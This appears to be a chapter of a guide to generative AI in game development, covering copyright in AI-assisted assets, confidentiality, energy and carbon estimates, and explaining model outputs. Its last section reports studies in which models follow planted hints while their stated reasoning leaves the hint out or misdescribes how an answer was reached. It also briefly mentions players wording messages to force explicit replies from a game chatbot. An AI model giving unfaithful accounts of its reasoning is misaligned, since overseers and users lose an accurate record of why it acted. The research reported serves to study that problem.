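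Authors keep their copyright when they use AI as an aid. A writer who asks a model for an outline and then writes her own scene owns the scene, and removing a stray object from a painting with an AI tool does not affect the painting's copyright. The US Copyright Office also says that a film with generated backgrounds is protected as a whole, although the backgrounds alone are not. The same reasoning should apply to games, so a rival would not gain the right to sell copies of a game because a few of its textures were generated.

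### Registration and disclaimers

Copyright arises automatically, but an American owner normally has to register a work before suing over it. An applicant must tell the U.S. Copyright Office about any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. This exclusion, called a disclaimer, takes one sentence. Under the same rule, someone who publishes an old novel with new illustrations has to exclude the novel. The Office does not ask for a list of tools or the percentage each one contributed, and it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

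Leaving out the disclaimer is not worth the risk, because a court can invalidate the registration. A registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, which is much of its value in a lawsuit. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Allen's application did not mention AI, but the Office learned he had used it after the picture attracted national press attention. If a studio declares its AI use on Steam but omits it from its registration, the declaration is public evidence against it.

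### Britain, China and Japan

British law protects some works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. In 2006, a judge applied it in a dispute over a coin-operated pool game. He held that the author of the frames the machine drew on its screen was the designer, who had devised the game's look and rules and written the program, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic.

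On that reasoning, a studio would own whatever its shopkeeper generates during play. However, the model's developer might also count as the person who made the necessary arrangements. The British government reviewed the provision in 2022 and found no case that applied it to AI. It consulted on the subject again in December 2024. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation.

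In China, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man was the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court thought this reflected his personal judgement. The ruling does not bind other courts, and in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because the claimant could not document the creative process. Under Japan's official guidance, relevant factors include the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the choice among results, and any later changes by a person. Some of the effort that the US Copyright Office disregards may therefore help a claim in Japan.

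Courts normally apply the law of the country where the copying took place, so a studio might own the copyright in an AI-generated portrait in China while nobody owns it in the United States.

### What the studio owns of the shopkeeper

The clearest case under American rules is an unedited portrait. If the artist picks one of the twenty images and ships it unchanged, a rival may put that face in its own game or print it on mugs. The studio has to disclaim the portrait when it registers copyright in the game. The studio still owns the personality and history its writer gave the widow, so a rival who copied her face, backstory and manner of speaking together would be taking a serious risk. Copyright doesn't cover her name, but the studio may be able to register it as a trademark, which stops competitors from using it in ways that confuse buyers.

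If the artist instead repaints the portrait, giving the widow a broken nose, a patched shawl and light from a lamp below, the studio owns those changes. Anyone can copy the pose, the framing and whatever else the artist left as the generator made it. A rival who sees only the finished picture can't tell which parts those are, so copying any of it is risky. But if the studio sues, it should expect the rival's lawyers to ask for the original output, which would limit the claim to the differences between the two images. The copyright application should claim the repainting and disclaim the generated base. If the artist only smoothed the skin and sharpened the picture, there may be nothing to claim.

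The studio has a stronger claim to the sixty lines of dialogue, because the writer rewrote most of them and the studio owns the new wording. It may also own the selection and order of the whole set, because choosing and arranging sixty lines from two hundred involves far more decisions than choosing one image from twenty. A rival may reuse the lines that the writer left unchanged, and very short lines such as "Mind the step" are not protected by copyright, whoever wrote them. The application should disclaim the AI-generated text. The writer's expression survives translation into German and Japanese, so copying the German script would still infringe the English one, even though nobody owns the model's choice of German words. The same is true of the synthetic voice, since a rival who copies the audio also copies the lines.

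The U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that nobody owns the copyright in lines the shopkeeper generates during play, because no person at the studio chose their wording and the player only asked a question. A rival could copy those lines into its own game, except for any passages that repeat text from the writer's prompt. The prompt itself can have copyright if it is creative enough, as a page of character description usually is. The studio should claim copyright in the prompt and the code, and exclude text generated during play. The player owns any original writing she typed, unless the game's terms provide otherwise.

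What the studio can claim therefore depends on the order of work. If the artist sketches the widow and the generator finishes the picture, the studio can claim at least the sketch. If the generator goes first, the studio can claim only what the artist changed.

### Records that prove who made what

The Office asked Allen for his prompts, the image he first accepted from Midjourney and a description of his later edits. He gave only a general description of the prompts. A studio should be able to produce all three for any asset it would go to court over, along with the layered image file or successive drafts, the name of the person who did the work, the tool and its version, and the dates.

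Most studios already use version control, software that stores every saved state of a file. It collects nearly all of this if staff save the raw output before editing it. People often paint straight over the generated image instead, which destroys the only proof of how much they changed. Sketches for assets made without AI are also worth keeping, because an opponent may claim that a model produced the assets. Logs of live conversations are mainly useful for explaining what a character said.

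Records of authorship do not help a studio if the author never transferred the rights. In the United States, a freelance artist usually keeps the copyright in her work unless a contract assigns it to the studio. The contract should also require her to say where she used AI and to hand over the raw output, since the studio can't write an honest disclaimer without knowing which parts were generated.

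### Limits in the model's licence

OpenAI's terms assign the customer OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any", so the customer receives no copyright where none exists. A provider's terms can also restrict what a studio does with an output, whether or not anyone owns the copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A studio that wants to train a small in-game model on shopkeeper replies from a hosted model should get written permission first. The small model would hardly compete with ChatGPT, but the provider may interpret the restriction more broadly.

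Rights can also depend on the price plan. Midjourney's terms have required companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to buy a more expensive plan to own the images they generate. The music generator Suno and the voice service ElevenLabs have limited free accounts to non-commercial use. A studio can accidentally breach such terms if a designer makes placeholder music on a free account and it ends up in the finished game.

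Open-weight models also have licence conditions. Meta's Llama licence requires a "Built with Llama" notice, and the licence for Llama 3.2's image-reading models excluded companies based in the European Union. Because providers revise their terms, the studio should save a copy on the day it generates anything it may ship.

These terms do not bind a rival who copies the portrait from the finished game, so the studio can face restrictions on an image that everyone else may use freely.

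### Unreleased material in hosted tools

Staff can leak confidential material by entering it into a hosted tool. A writer who pastes in the last act of an unannounced game to check its pacing has given a copy to another company. Consumer versions of chatbots often use conversations for training unless the user switches that off, though business contracts usually rule out such training. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on its staff's devices after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT.

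The model could later reproduce the secret ending for a stranger, as people often imagine, but the near-zero memorisation of most books suggests this is unlikely.

Confidential material is more likely to leak in ordinary ways. Midjourney shows users' images and prompts in a public gallery by default, so an artist whose plan doesn't allow private images can reveal a character before the studio announces it. In 2025 search engines indexed conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link. The same year, a court in the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, so a company may be unable to keep its promise to delete data.

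An early leak does more harm when the material is AI-generated. A studio that finds a stolen hand-painted portrait online can demand its removal under copyright law, but it has no such right over an unedited AI-generated one. Before release, the studio's main protection for such a picture is secrecy, and trade secret law helps only owners who took reasonable steps to keep the secret. Staff may also break the studio's agreements with other companies by uploading a console maker's confidential documentation or another company's licensed characters to an AI service. For anything not yet announced, the safest arrangement is a business account whose provider does not train on uploads and keeps them only briefly, or an open-weight model run on the studio's own machines.

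### Whether publishers avoid AI assets because they cannot own them

People in the industry often say that large publishers avoid AI-generated assets because they could not own them. Some evidence supports this. In October 2025 Strauss Zelnick, chief executive of Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, said at a CNBC event that intellectual property created with AI cannot be protected. That is true of an unedited AI image but overstated for the mix of human and AI work that studios usually produce.

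The claim is not true of publishers in general. Activision has disclosed on Steam that it used generative AI tools to help develop some assets in *Call of Duty*, and in October 2025 Electronic Arts announced a partnership with Stability AI whose first project was tools for making surface textures. Visual assets were also the most common use among the Japanese companies in the survey that Haddick reported. Even publishers with expensive lawyers evidently accept not owning some of their material.

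When publishers hold back from using generative AI, ownership is only one possible reason. When Valve turned away games with AI assets in 2023, it was concerned about whether developers had the rights to the training data. Executives also know that players and artists dislike generated art, and a legal obstacle is easier to announce than a fear of bad reviews, so public remarks aren't enough to tell which of these motives is behind a decision.

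Publishers probably keep AI generators away from characters they expect to license for decades, because a character's face is worth much less to them if anyone may print it on a T-shirt. Losing control of a barrel texture costs them almost nothing. Smaller studios encounter the ownership issue through publishing agreements, which usually require the developer to guarantee that it owns everything in the game. A studio that ships an unedited AI-generated portrait may have broken that guarantee even before a rival copies the portrait, so it should negotiate an exception for AI-generated material before signing.

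## Estimating the energy and carbon cost

Generating a barrel texture uses electricity only once, so most of an energy estimate concerns content generated live during play. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to find an energy figure per request that fits the studio's model, reply length and hardware. Published figures for an ordinary chatbot answer range from under 0.1 to about 3 watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour.

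### The formula

For any period, a studio can estimate:

emissions = (requests × energy per request × carbon intensity of the grid) + a share of training + a share of hardware

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply. It is measured in CO2 equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. *Hot Games* (Hazas, Dalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2024 world average of 0.445 kg CO2e per kWh.

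The energy used by one request can be estimated as its share of a server's energy use. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) models a server with eight GPUs, the chips that run most large models, which draws about 7.1 kW when busy. If the server produces 2,300 tokens a second across all users, a 300-token reply takes 0.13 seconds of its time and uses 0.26 Wh. Cooling and power conversion add perhaps a fifth, bringing the total to 0.31 Wh.

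*Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware share by multiplying the hours of GPU time by the manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour. The training share is harder to estimate because it depends on how many requests the model answers in its lifetime, which providers don't publish. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours. That adds about 0.13 Wh to each request if the model answers ten billion requests, and about 0.013 Wh if it answers a hundred billion.

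It is debatable whether a studio should count any of the emissions from training a model that another company built. The model would exist without the studio's business, but customers' fees pay for training the next one. The clearest approach is for the studio to report the energy used to run the model first, give its share of training separately with the assumptions behind it, and count in full any fine-tuning it does itself.

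### Where the per-request figures come from

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Google's own measurements of the power drawn by the machines behind its Gemini assistant, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They report a median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt for May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, spare machines waiting for traffic 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. When they counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh, so a benchmark that measures only the chips can miss more than half the energy.

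The 0.24 Wh figure leaves out training, the network outside Google's data centres and the user's own device. Google did not say how long the median prompt or its reply was, so nobody can tell how closely it resembles a question to a shopkeeper. The median is also unusual because Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and used the average for whichever model answered the middle prompt. Vahdat and Dean (2025) state in a footnote to Google's summary, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, that no independent third party has verified the data.

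Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft instead simulated the energy used per query, in a study published in *Joule*. They used speed benchmarks for open-weight models and drew 10,000 random combinations of reply length, server power and data-centre overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh and the interquartile range (the middle half of the results) was 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, assuming 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens. They then raised the median output to 5,000 tokens, which is typical of reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. This increased the median energy use to 3.91 Wh, with an interquartile range of 2.15 to 7.05 Wh. The estimate for long replies is probably too low, because the simulation holds a server's speed constant for very long replies and real servers slow down.

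Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, now gives a higher estimate of the energy used by a short chat. Its earlier article, *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, estimated 0.3 Wh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The newer figure includes a share of the energy spent developing the model, which probably explains much of the difference.

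Jegham and colleagues, working from outside the companies, estimated each model's energy use by combining its public response times with assumptions about its hardware. They estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query and more than 33 Wh for a long prompt to either reasoning model, o3 or DeepSeek-R1. These results depend heavily on the assumption that each server handles eight requests at a time.

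Batching, or handling requests together, explains most of the disagreement between older and newer energy figures. A GPU that answers one person at a time wastes most of its capacity. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures 46 models on data-centre GPUs and finds that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Oviedo and colleagues compare two measurements of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The AI Energy Score project, which runs one request at a time, got 1.72 Wh per query, and a test under conditions close to commercial service got 0.08 Wh. The often-repeated figure of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query dates from 2023 and also ignores batching.

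The two lowest headline numbers come from companies that sell AI, which is a reason for caution. But Chung's group at the University of Michigan, which does not sell AI, had earlier measured 0.21 Wh for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimate. The Michigan figure covers only the GPUs, and adding the rest of the server would bring it close to Oviedo's.

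### Medians, clean-energy credits and water

A studio that multiplies the median energy per request by its number of requests will underestimate the total, because a few very long answers use much of the energy and raise the mean without moving the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice their median. Part of the gap comes from a 31 percent allowance for spare servers, uneven demand and networking, and the rest comes from long replies. Capping the length of characters' replies removes most of this problem, but 0.73 Wh is the safer estimate for a game without a cap.

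Carbon estimates depend on the accounting method as well as the energy used. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 g CO2e per prompt using market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys under contract. This method puts Google's electricity at 94 g per kWh for 2024. The grids that supply its data centres emitted 345 g per kWh on average, which raises the estimate to about 0.09 g per prompt. The higher, location-based rate is fairer for comparisons with playing at home, since the player's PC gets no such credit.

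Neither rate captures the local effects of a particular data centre. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines to power its data centre there. A studio choosing a provider can ask about such effects, although the formula does not include them.

Published figures for water differ even more. Google reports 0.26 mL per prompt, about five drops, while the French developer Mistral reported 45 mL for a 400-token reply in a life-cycle assessment of its own model. Google's figure covers the water that evaporates when it cools its data centres, but not the water consumed by power stations. Jegham and colleagues put the latter at about 3.1 litres per kWh for American electricity, roughly ten times the on-site figure they use for Microsoft's data centres. Including it would raise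 Google's figure to about 1 mL per prompt. Sixty replies an hour from the shopkeeper would then use about 60 mL of water, compared with 2.7 litres at Mistral's rate. Studios cannot resolve a difference that large, so a water estimate should state the method behind it.

### An hour of play

A studio can judge whether 0.31 Wh is a lot by comparing it with the energy people already use to play. Hazas and colleagues estimate that an average PC on Steam draws 305.1 W during play. They combine Steam's survey of its users' hardware with the rated power of popular components. Rated power describes a component under heavy load, so a PC running an undemanding village game probably draws less.

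The study estimates that the whole sector emits 62.5 million tonnes of CO2e a year. Making consoles, PCs and monitors accounts for 24.3 million tonnes, playing on them for 17.7 million, development and publishing for 8.8 million, cloud gaming for 6.9 million and downloads for 4.7 million. The study describes its estimate as rough. It leaves out mobile games, which it calls perhaps its biggest omission, as well as multiplayer servers and the electricity that Nintendo's Switch consoles use. The stated inputs for PC play also give 9.2 million tonnes rather than the 9.8 million used in the total, but this discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties.

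The study has no category for AI. It mentions AI rendering, NPC behaviour and procedural content as uses whose energy implications are "not yet well-characterised". Emissions from some of the AI that studios use in development may be included in the corporate emissions reports without being listed separately, depending on whether each company counted its cloud services.

For a first estimate, suppose one player sends the shopkeeper 60 requests in an hour. In a busier village, 25 characters might each call the model every ten seconds, whether or not the player is talking to them.

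| One hour of play | Requests | Energy | Share of the PC's 305 Wh | Emissions at 0.445 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper, short replies (0.31 Wh) | 60 | 18.6 Wh | 6% | 8 g |
| Shopkeeper, long reasoning (3.91 Wh) | 60 | 235 Wh | 77% | 104 g |
| 25 characters, short replies | 9,000 | 2,790 Wh | 914% | 1,240 g |

A talkative shopkeeper adds little to the electricity that PC gaming uses, but a village of characters whose AI runs continuously uses nine times as much as the PC. If the first row applied to every hour that people spend on Steam, it would add about 0.56 million tonnes of emissions a year, less than one percent of the sector's total. The third row would add 84 million tonnes, more than the whole sector emits now.

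The number of calls matters most, and it is a design decision that players cannot see. Reply length, including any hidden reasoning, comes next. The shopkeeper's replies run to about 40 tokens rather than 300, so the first row is probably several times too high for her, although the server still has to process her 800-token prompt each time. For a character with a long memory, the estimate would be too low. Oviedo and colleagues fix the input at 500 tokens and warn that prompts of around 100,000 tokens would use substantially more energy.

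If a hundred players share a server with the 25 villagers in the third row, each player's share of the electricity the villagers use falls to 28 Wh an hour. The comparison also depends on the device. A handheld console may draw only about 10 W, in which case even the short conversation would use more electricity than the console itself.

Across the whole game, the shopkeeper's 200,000 requests a day use 62 kWh a day and emit about 10 tonnes of CO2e a year. Mian and colleagues' hypothetical large game, with 50 million requests a day, would emit about 2,500 tonnes a year.

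### Running the model on the player's machine

In their 2024 survey, Gallotta and colleagues consider sustainability especially pressing when the model runs locally, because consumer hardware usually runs on non-renewable power. Later measurements support part of this concern.

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj et al., 2026) tested 18 open-weight models with half a billion to seven billion parameters on an ordinary gaming graphics card, the RTX 4060 Ti. The card's power was sampled twice a second while each model answered 15 prompts three times. The smallest model used 0.27 joules per token and the largest about 2.5 (one Wh is 3,600 joules), so a 300-token reply used between 0.02 and 0.21 Wh. Sixty replies an hour would use between 1.4 and 12.4 Wh, less than the 18.6 Wh for a large hosted model.

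The local model uses less energy in that comparison only because it is much smaller. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token for a 32-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU with a full batch. The seven-billion-parameter models needed about 16 times as much on the gaming card, despite being less than a quarter of the size. The gap is still about tenfold after allowing for the energy used by the rest of the data centre. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a hosted 70-billion-parameter model uses 0.09 Wh per query, which is also less than half of what the seven-billion-parameter models use at home.

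Two other comparisons also suggest that local hardware is less energy-efficient than data-centre hardware. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran identical models on both kinds of chip and found that the data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt. They ran one query at a time, which removes the advantage of batching, so the test compares only the chips. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) reports 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query for large models on a dedicated Mac Studio, against 1.6 Wh in the cloud. This comparison is weaker evidence because the cloud figure is an estimate from the literature, not a measurement.

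The survey's point about dirty electricity is weaker. Ostrovsky reports that American data centres now get roughly 65 percent of their electricity from non-renewable sources, compared with about 57 percent for the US grid, because companies in a hurry have installed gas turbines. A player in a country with clean electricity may use cleaner power than a data centre elsewhere.

A local model shares the graphics card with the game. Zähl and colleagues mostly chose models that need no more than 8 GB of memory, which is still half of what their card has. Their figures cover only the card, but this omission matters less than it would in a data centre because the processor and fans are already on in a PC that is running a game.

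The larger environmental risk of local models is that players could buy new hardware to run them. Hazas and colleagues put the manufacture and transport of a gaming laptop at about 308 kg CO2e. At 8 g an hour, a player would have to talk to a shopkeeper run on a hosted model for about 37,000 hours to emit as much. A studio that ships a local model should therefore choose one that runs on machines its players already own, even if a bigger one would be more efficient per unit of quality. The characters may be duller as a result, as in *Killer on Board*.

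### Images, video and the studio's own tools

Image generation during development uses a small share of the energy. Chung and colleagues found that energy use varies twentyfold between image models, depending on size, resolution and the number of steps each model takes to refine a picture. Video needs 10 to 100 times as much energy as images, and the least energy-intensive video they measured took 26 kilojoules, or 7.2 Wh. Even if each of the twenty portraits of the shopkeeper used that much, together they would use 144 Wh, about as much as half an hour of play on one PC.

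HunyuanVideo, the most energy-intensive model in the study, used 1.16 megajoules (322 Wh) to generate a single video clip of 129 frames. That is slightly more energy than an hour of play uses, for about five seconds of footage. The figure covers only the GPUs. A team that generates hundreds of trial clips for a cutscene should include them in its estimate.

World models generate the game's picture frame by frame in response to the player's input, in place of a conventional game engine. Measurements of their energy use are hard to find, and the figures for video generators are a poor substitute. At HunyuanVideo's energy use per frame, an hour at 24 frames a second would take over 200 kWh, too much for a commercial game. The hardware's power rating gives a better estimate. If a world model keeps one GPU rated at 1,000 W fully busy for one player, an hour takes up to 1 kWh before cooling, more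 than three times what the PC uses. Hazas and colleagues assume 150 W for cloud gaming, where a data centre renders an ordinary game and streams it. Serving several players from one GPU would narrow the difference.

Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, probably use more energy than anything else in development. Willison (2026) reports an estimate by Simon Couch, a programmer who uses Anthropic's Claude Code heavily, that a day of his use takes about as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or roughly one dishwasher run. Agents for 50 such programmers would use about 15 megawatt-hours a year, the same order of magnitude as the live shopkeeper with ten thousand daily players. Few programmers use agents that heavily, and the estimate is based on one person's logs.

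Agents also make GPU-only figures less reliable. While an agent runs a test or reads files, ordinary processors do the work and the GPU sits idle. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that measuring only the GPUs misses 41 to 45 percent of the system's power, so a GPU-only figure must be multiplied by about 1.7 or 1.8 to estimate the total. Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy is also about 1.7.

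### Reducing the energy

Calling the model less often would save more energy in the village of 25 characters than any other change, and players would hardly notice it. Only one character at a time is likely to be in conversation. If the other 24 call the model every five minutes and follow scripted routines in between, hourly requests fall from 9,000 to 648, and hourly energy use falls from 2,790 Wh to about 200 Wh.

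**Caching.** Gallotta and colleagues describe the stored combinations in *Infinite Craft* as a way to keep results consistent, but they also save energy, because each stored answer the game reuses saves a whole request. In free conversation, players are less likely to repeat the same words. A game can match similar questions, such as "is the bridge safe?" and "can I cross the bridge?", but it may then give an outdated answer, such as saying the bridge is unsafe after a flood has gone down. Hosted services can also reuse their processing of an unchanged opening to the prompt, so the shopkeeper's personality and rules should come first and the changing details last.

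A shorter prompt doesn't guarantee less computation. In *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models*, Tanaka and Simo-Serra (2024) had a model write board-game rules in a formal language. The language's full grammar is 15,442 tokens long, while an extract with only the rules a given game needs averages 1,031. But the model has to write the extract first and then correct its work over repeated calls. Output tokens also usually use far more energy than input tokens.

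Turning off reasoning, which shortens replies, is the largest saving here. Chung and colleagues found that problem-solving with reasoning used an average of 4,625 joules per answer, 25 times the 184 joules used in ordinary conversation. Most of the difference came from replies being ten times as long. The rest arose because long replies fill up memory, leaving room for fewer requests in a batch. On the gaming card, Zähl and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised a four-billion-parameter model's energy use from 879 to 3,590 joules per prompt. A shopkeeper character rarely needs reasoning, but a detective whose alibi has to stay consistent might.

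Oviedo and colleagues estimate that better or smaller models alone could cut the energy use of the median query from 0.31 Wh to 0.08 Wh, improvements in how providers run their servers alone to 0.11 Wh, and newer hardware alone to 0.16 Wh. They expect the three changes together to cut it by a factor of 8 to 20. A studio controls only the choice of model, but Oviedo and colleagues' estimates for existing models already range from 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1.

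A game can also send easy questions to a small local model and hard ones to a large hosted model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this on a million real chat and reasoning queries and found savings of 60 to 80 percent, most of which remained when the system chose the wrong model a fifth of the time. They scored correct answers and single replies, so the result provides little evidence about whether a small model can stay in character for an hour.

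Generating the writer's two hundred draft lines in advance uses about 62 Wh once, while the live version uses a thousand times that every day. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the studio can also generate the lines in large batches and run the job where and when the grid is clean. Downloads offset a little of the saving. Hazas and colleagues use an older estimate of 20 Wh per gigabyte. At that rate, each player who downloads an extra gigabyte of recorded speech uses about as much energy as 65 live replies.

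Studios that host their own open-weight model on a rented server need to keep it ready even when almost nobody is playing. Özcan and colleagues put the power draw of an idle H100 GPU at about 60 W, which adds up to 1.4 kWh a day, about as much as 4,600 short requests use. For a game with a few hundred players, a shared hosted model will usually use less energy.

### Whether efficiency lowers the total

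Cheaper requests may lead to more of them, which economists call the rebound effect. Jegham and colleagues argue that this is already happening, with AI becoming cheaper and faster while its total consumption grows. Ostrovsky likewise observes that across the industry, larger models and more customers have outweighed the gains in efficiency. A game designer whose requests become ten times cheaper may use AI to generate every villager's behaviour, increasing total consumption.

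Oviedo and colleagues accept that efficiency does not guarantee lower energy use, but argue that forecasts of runaway demand have a poor record. One forecast in 1999 was that the internet would use half of the American grid's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at about 2 percent. They add that performance on many tasks stops improving beyond a certain model size, which limits how much computation anyone will want to buy. The historical argument is now weaker, since the power that data centres need has been roughly doubling every year. The argument about diminishing returns fits games quite well, at least for conversation, because a player can listen to only one character at a time.

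No similar limit applies to characters who talk among themselves while the player is elsewhere, and studios may be especially tempted to add these if a model is cheaper. A studio can set its own limit by capping the energy its AI characters use in each hour of play at, say, 10 percent of what the player's machine draws. On a 305 W PC, that allows about 98 short requests an hour, or several times as many with a small model. The studio would have to enforce the cap itself, since players seldom mention the environment in their reviews.

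## Explaining and reproducing what a model did

Players notice when an AI-driven character tells them something false, and someone at the studio then has to find out what happened.

### Who needs an explanation

A designer refining a level with a model's help may want to know why it moved the key behind a locked door, so that she can fix her request as well as the level. A tester needs to know which conditions produce a fault, because he can't confirm a fix without them. A player misled by a character wants to know whether the character was lying as part of the story or the software made a mistake. She may also want to know why a character accused her of murder, since models in one experiment with the deduction game *Werewolf* mentioned gender in the reasons they gave.

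When a game character says something offensive, a moderator has to decide who is responsible. RyzaChat is a phone game in which people talk to the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* series. In August 2026 the Japanese company SpiralAI accused some players of wording their messages to force explicit or out-of-character replies from her. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that the company plans to involve the authorities in serious cases. A model can also produce such replies when the player hasn't tried to elicit them, so a studio that accuses a player should have a record of the conversation as evidence.

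Scripted characters are much easier to explain than characters run by a language model. A scripted shopkeeper might follow the rule that if the bridge is flooded and the player asks about crossing, she speaks line 14. A programmer can read the rule, see that the game still marked the bridge as flooded two days after the water fell, and reproduce the fault from a saved game. In a large game, finding the cause may take days because thousands of rules interact, but it is somewhere in the files. A language model has no such rule to find, because its reply comes from billions of parameters acting on the whole prompt, and no single parameter represents the bridge.

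### Methods for explaining an output

A saliency map scores each word of the input by its influence on the output. The simplest method is to record the probability that the model gave to its reply, remove a word or phrase from the prompt and calculate the probability again. If the shopkeeper said that travellers need lamp oil for the ferry, and that reply becomes much less likely without the words "lamp oil" in her stock list, those words get a high score. The map shows a tester where to look in a long prompt, but not what the model did with the words. It can also miss a cause that appears twice, because deleting one copy changes little while the other remains.

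Concept-based explanations use activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. To test for greed, researchers could collect passages about greedy and generous characters, record the activations for both and find the direction in which they differ. They can then measure how far the activations behind a particular reply lie in that direction. This could show a writer whether the model represents the widow as greedy. But the method only covers concepts that somebody thought to test, and a concept can be present in the activations without affecting the reply.

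With a sparse autoencoder, researchers do not have to choose the concepts in advance. This second model learns to represent activations as a short list of active features, out of many thousands, and researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Newer tools describe activations in sentences. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a studio can use them on an open-weight model but usually not on a hosted one.

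Tools that interpret a model's activations may be less useful for explaining ordinary faults than they sound. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. Similar tools have helped researchers find habits that others had planted by fine-tuning, so a studio might still use them to check what its own fine-tuning added to a model.

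The easiest method is to ask the model for an explanation. A studio can request the reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or ask afterwards why the model gave that answer. This works on hosted models and takes no expertise, but many people rely on the explanations without checking them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7 percent depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how a model reached its answer.

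### Whether stated reasoning gives the real cause

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Barez and colleagues require that each stated step affects the answer, that the answer depends on those steps, and that the explanation leaves out no important cause. They also require sound logic, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions the change if and only if the decision changes.

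A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be unfaithful even for simple arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combined a remembered pattern for numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Doubts about written reasoning go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose that letter on new questions even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations did not mention the pattern. That year, Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the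 answer varied greatly between tasks.

In most later experiments, researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint probably caused the switch, faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

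Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, 41,832 runs in all. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size and a lot on the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The lower rate is more relevant to games, because a character's prompt usually includes the conversation so far. A false statement the character has already made may affect her next reply without appearing in the reasoning.

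The exact rates depend on the judge, and a second classifier gave an overall figure of 82.6 percent. The gap between the models' thinking text and their answers was larger. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts, but in only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. A studio that logs only what the character says therefore loses much of the evidence, and some providers of hosted models return only a summary of the thinking.

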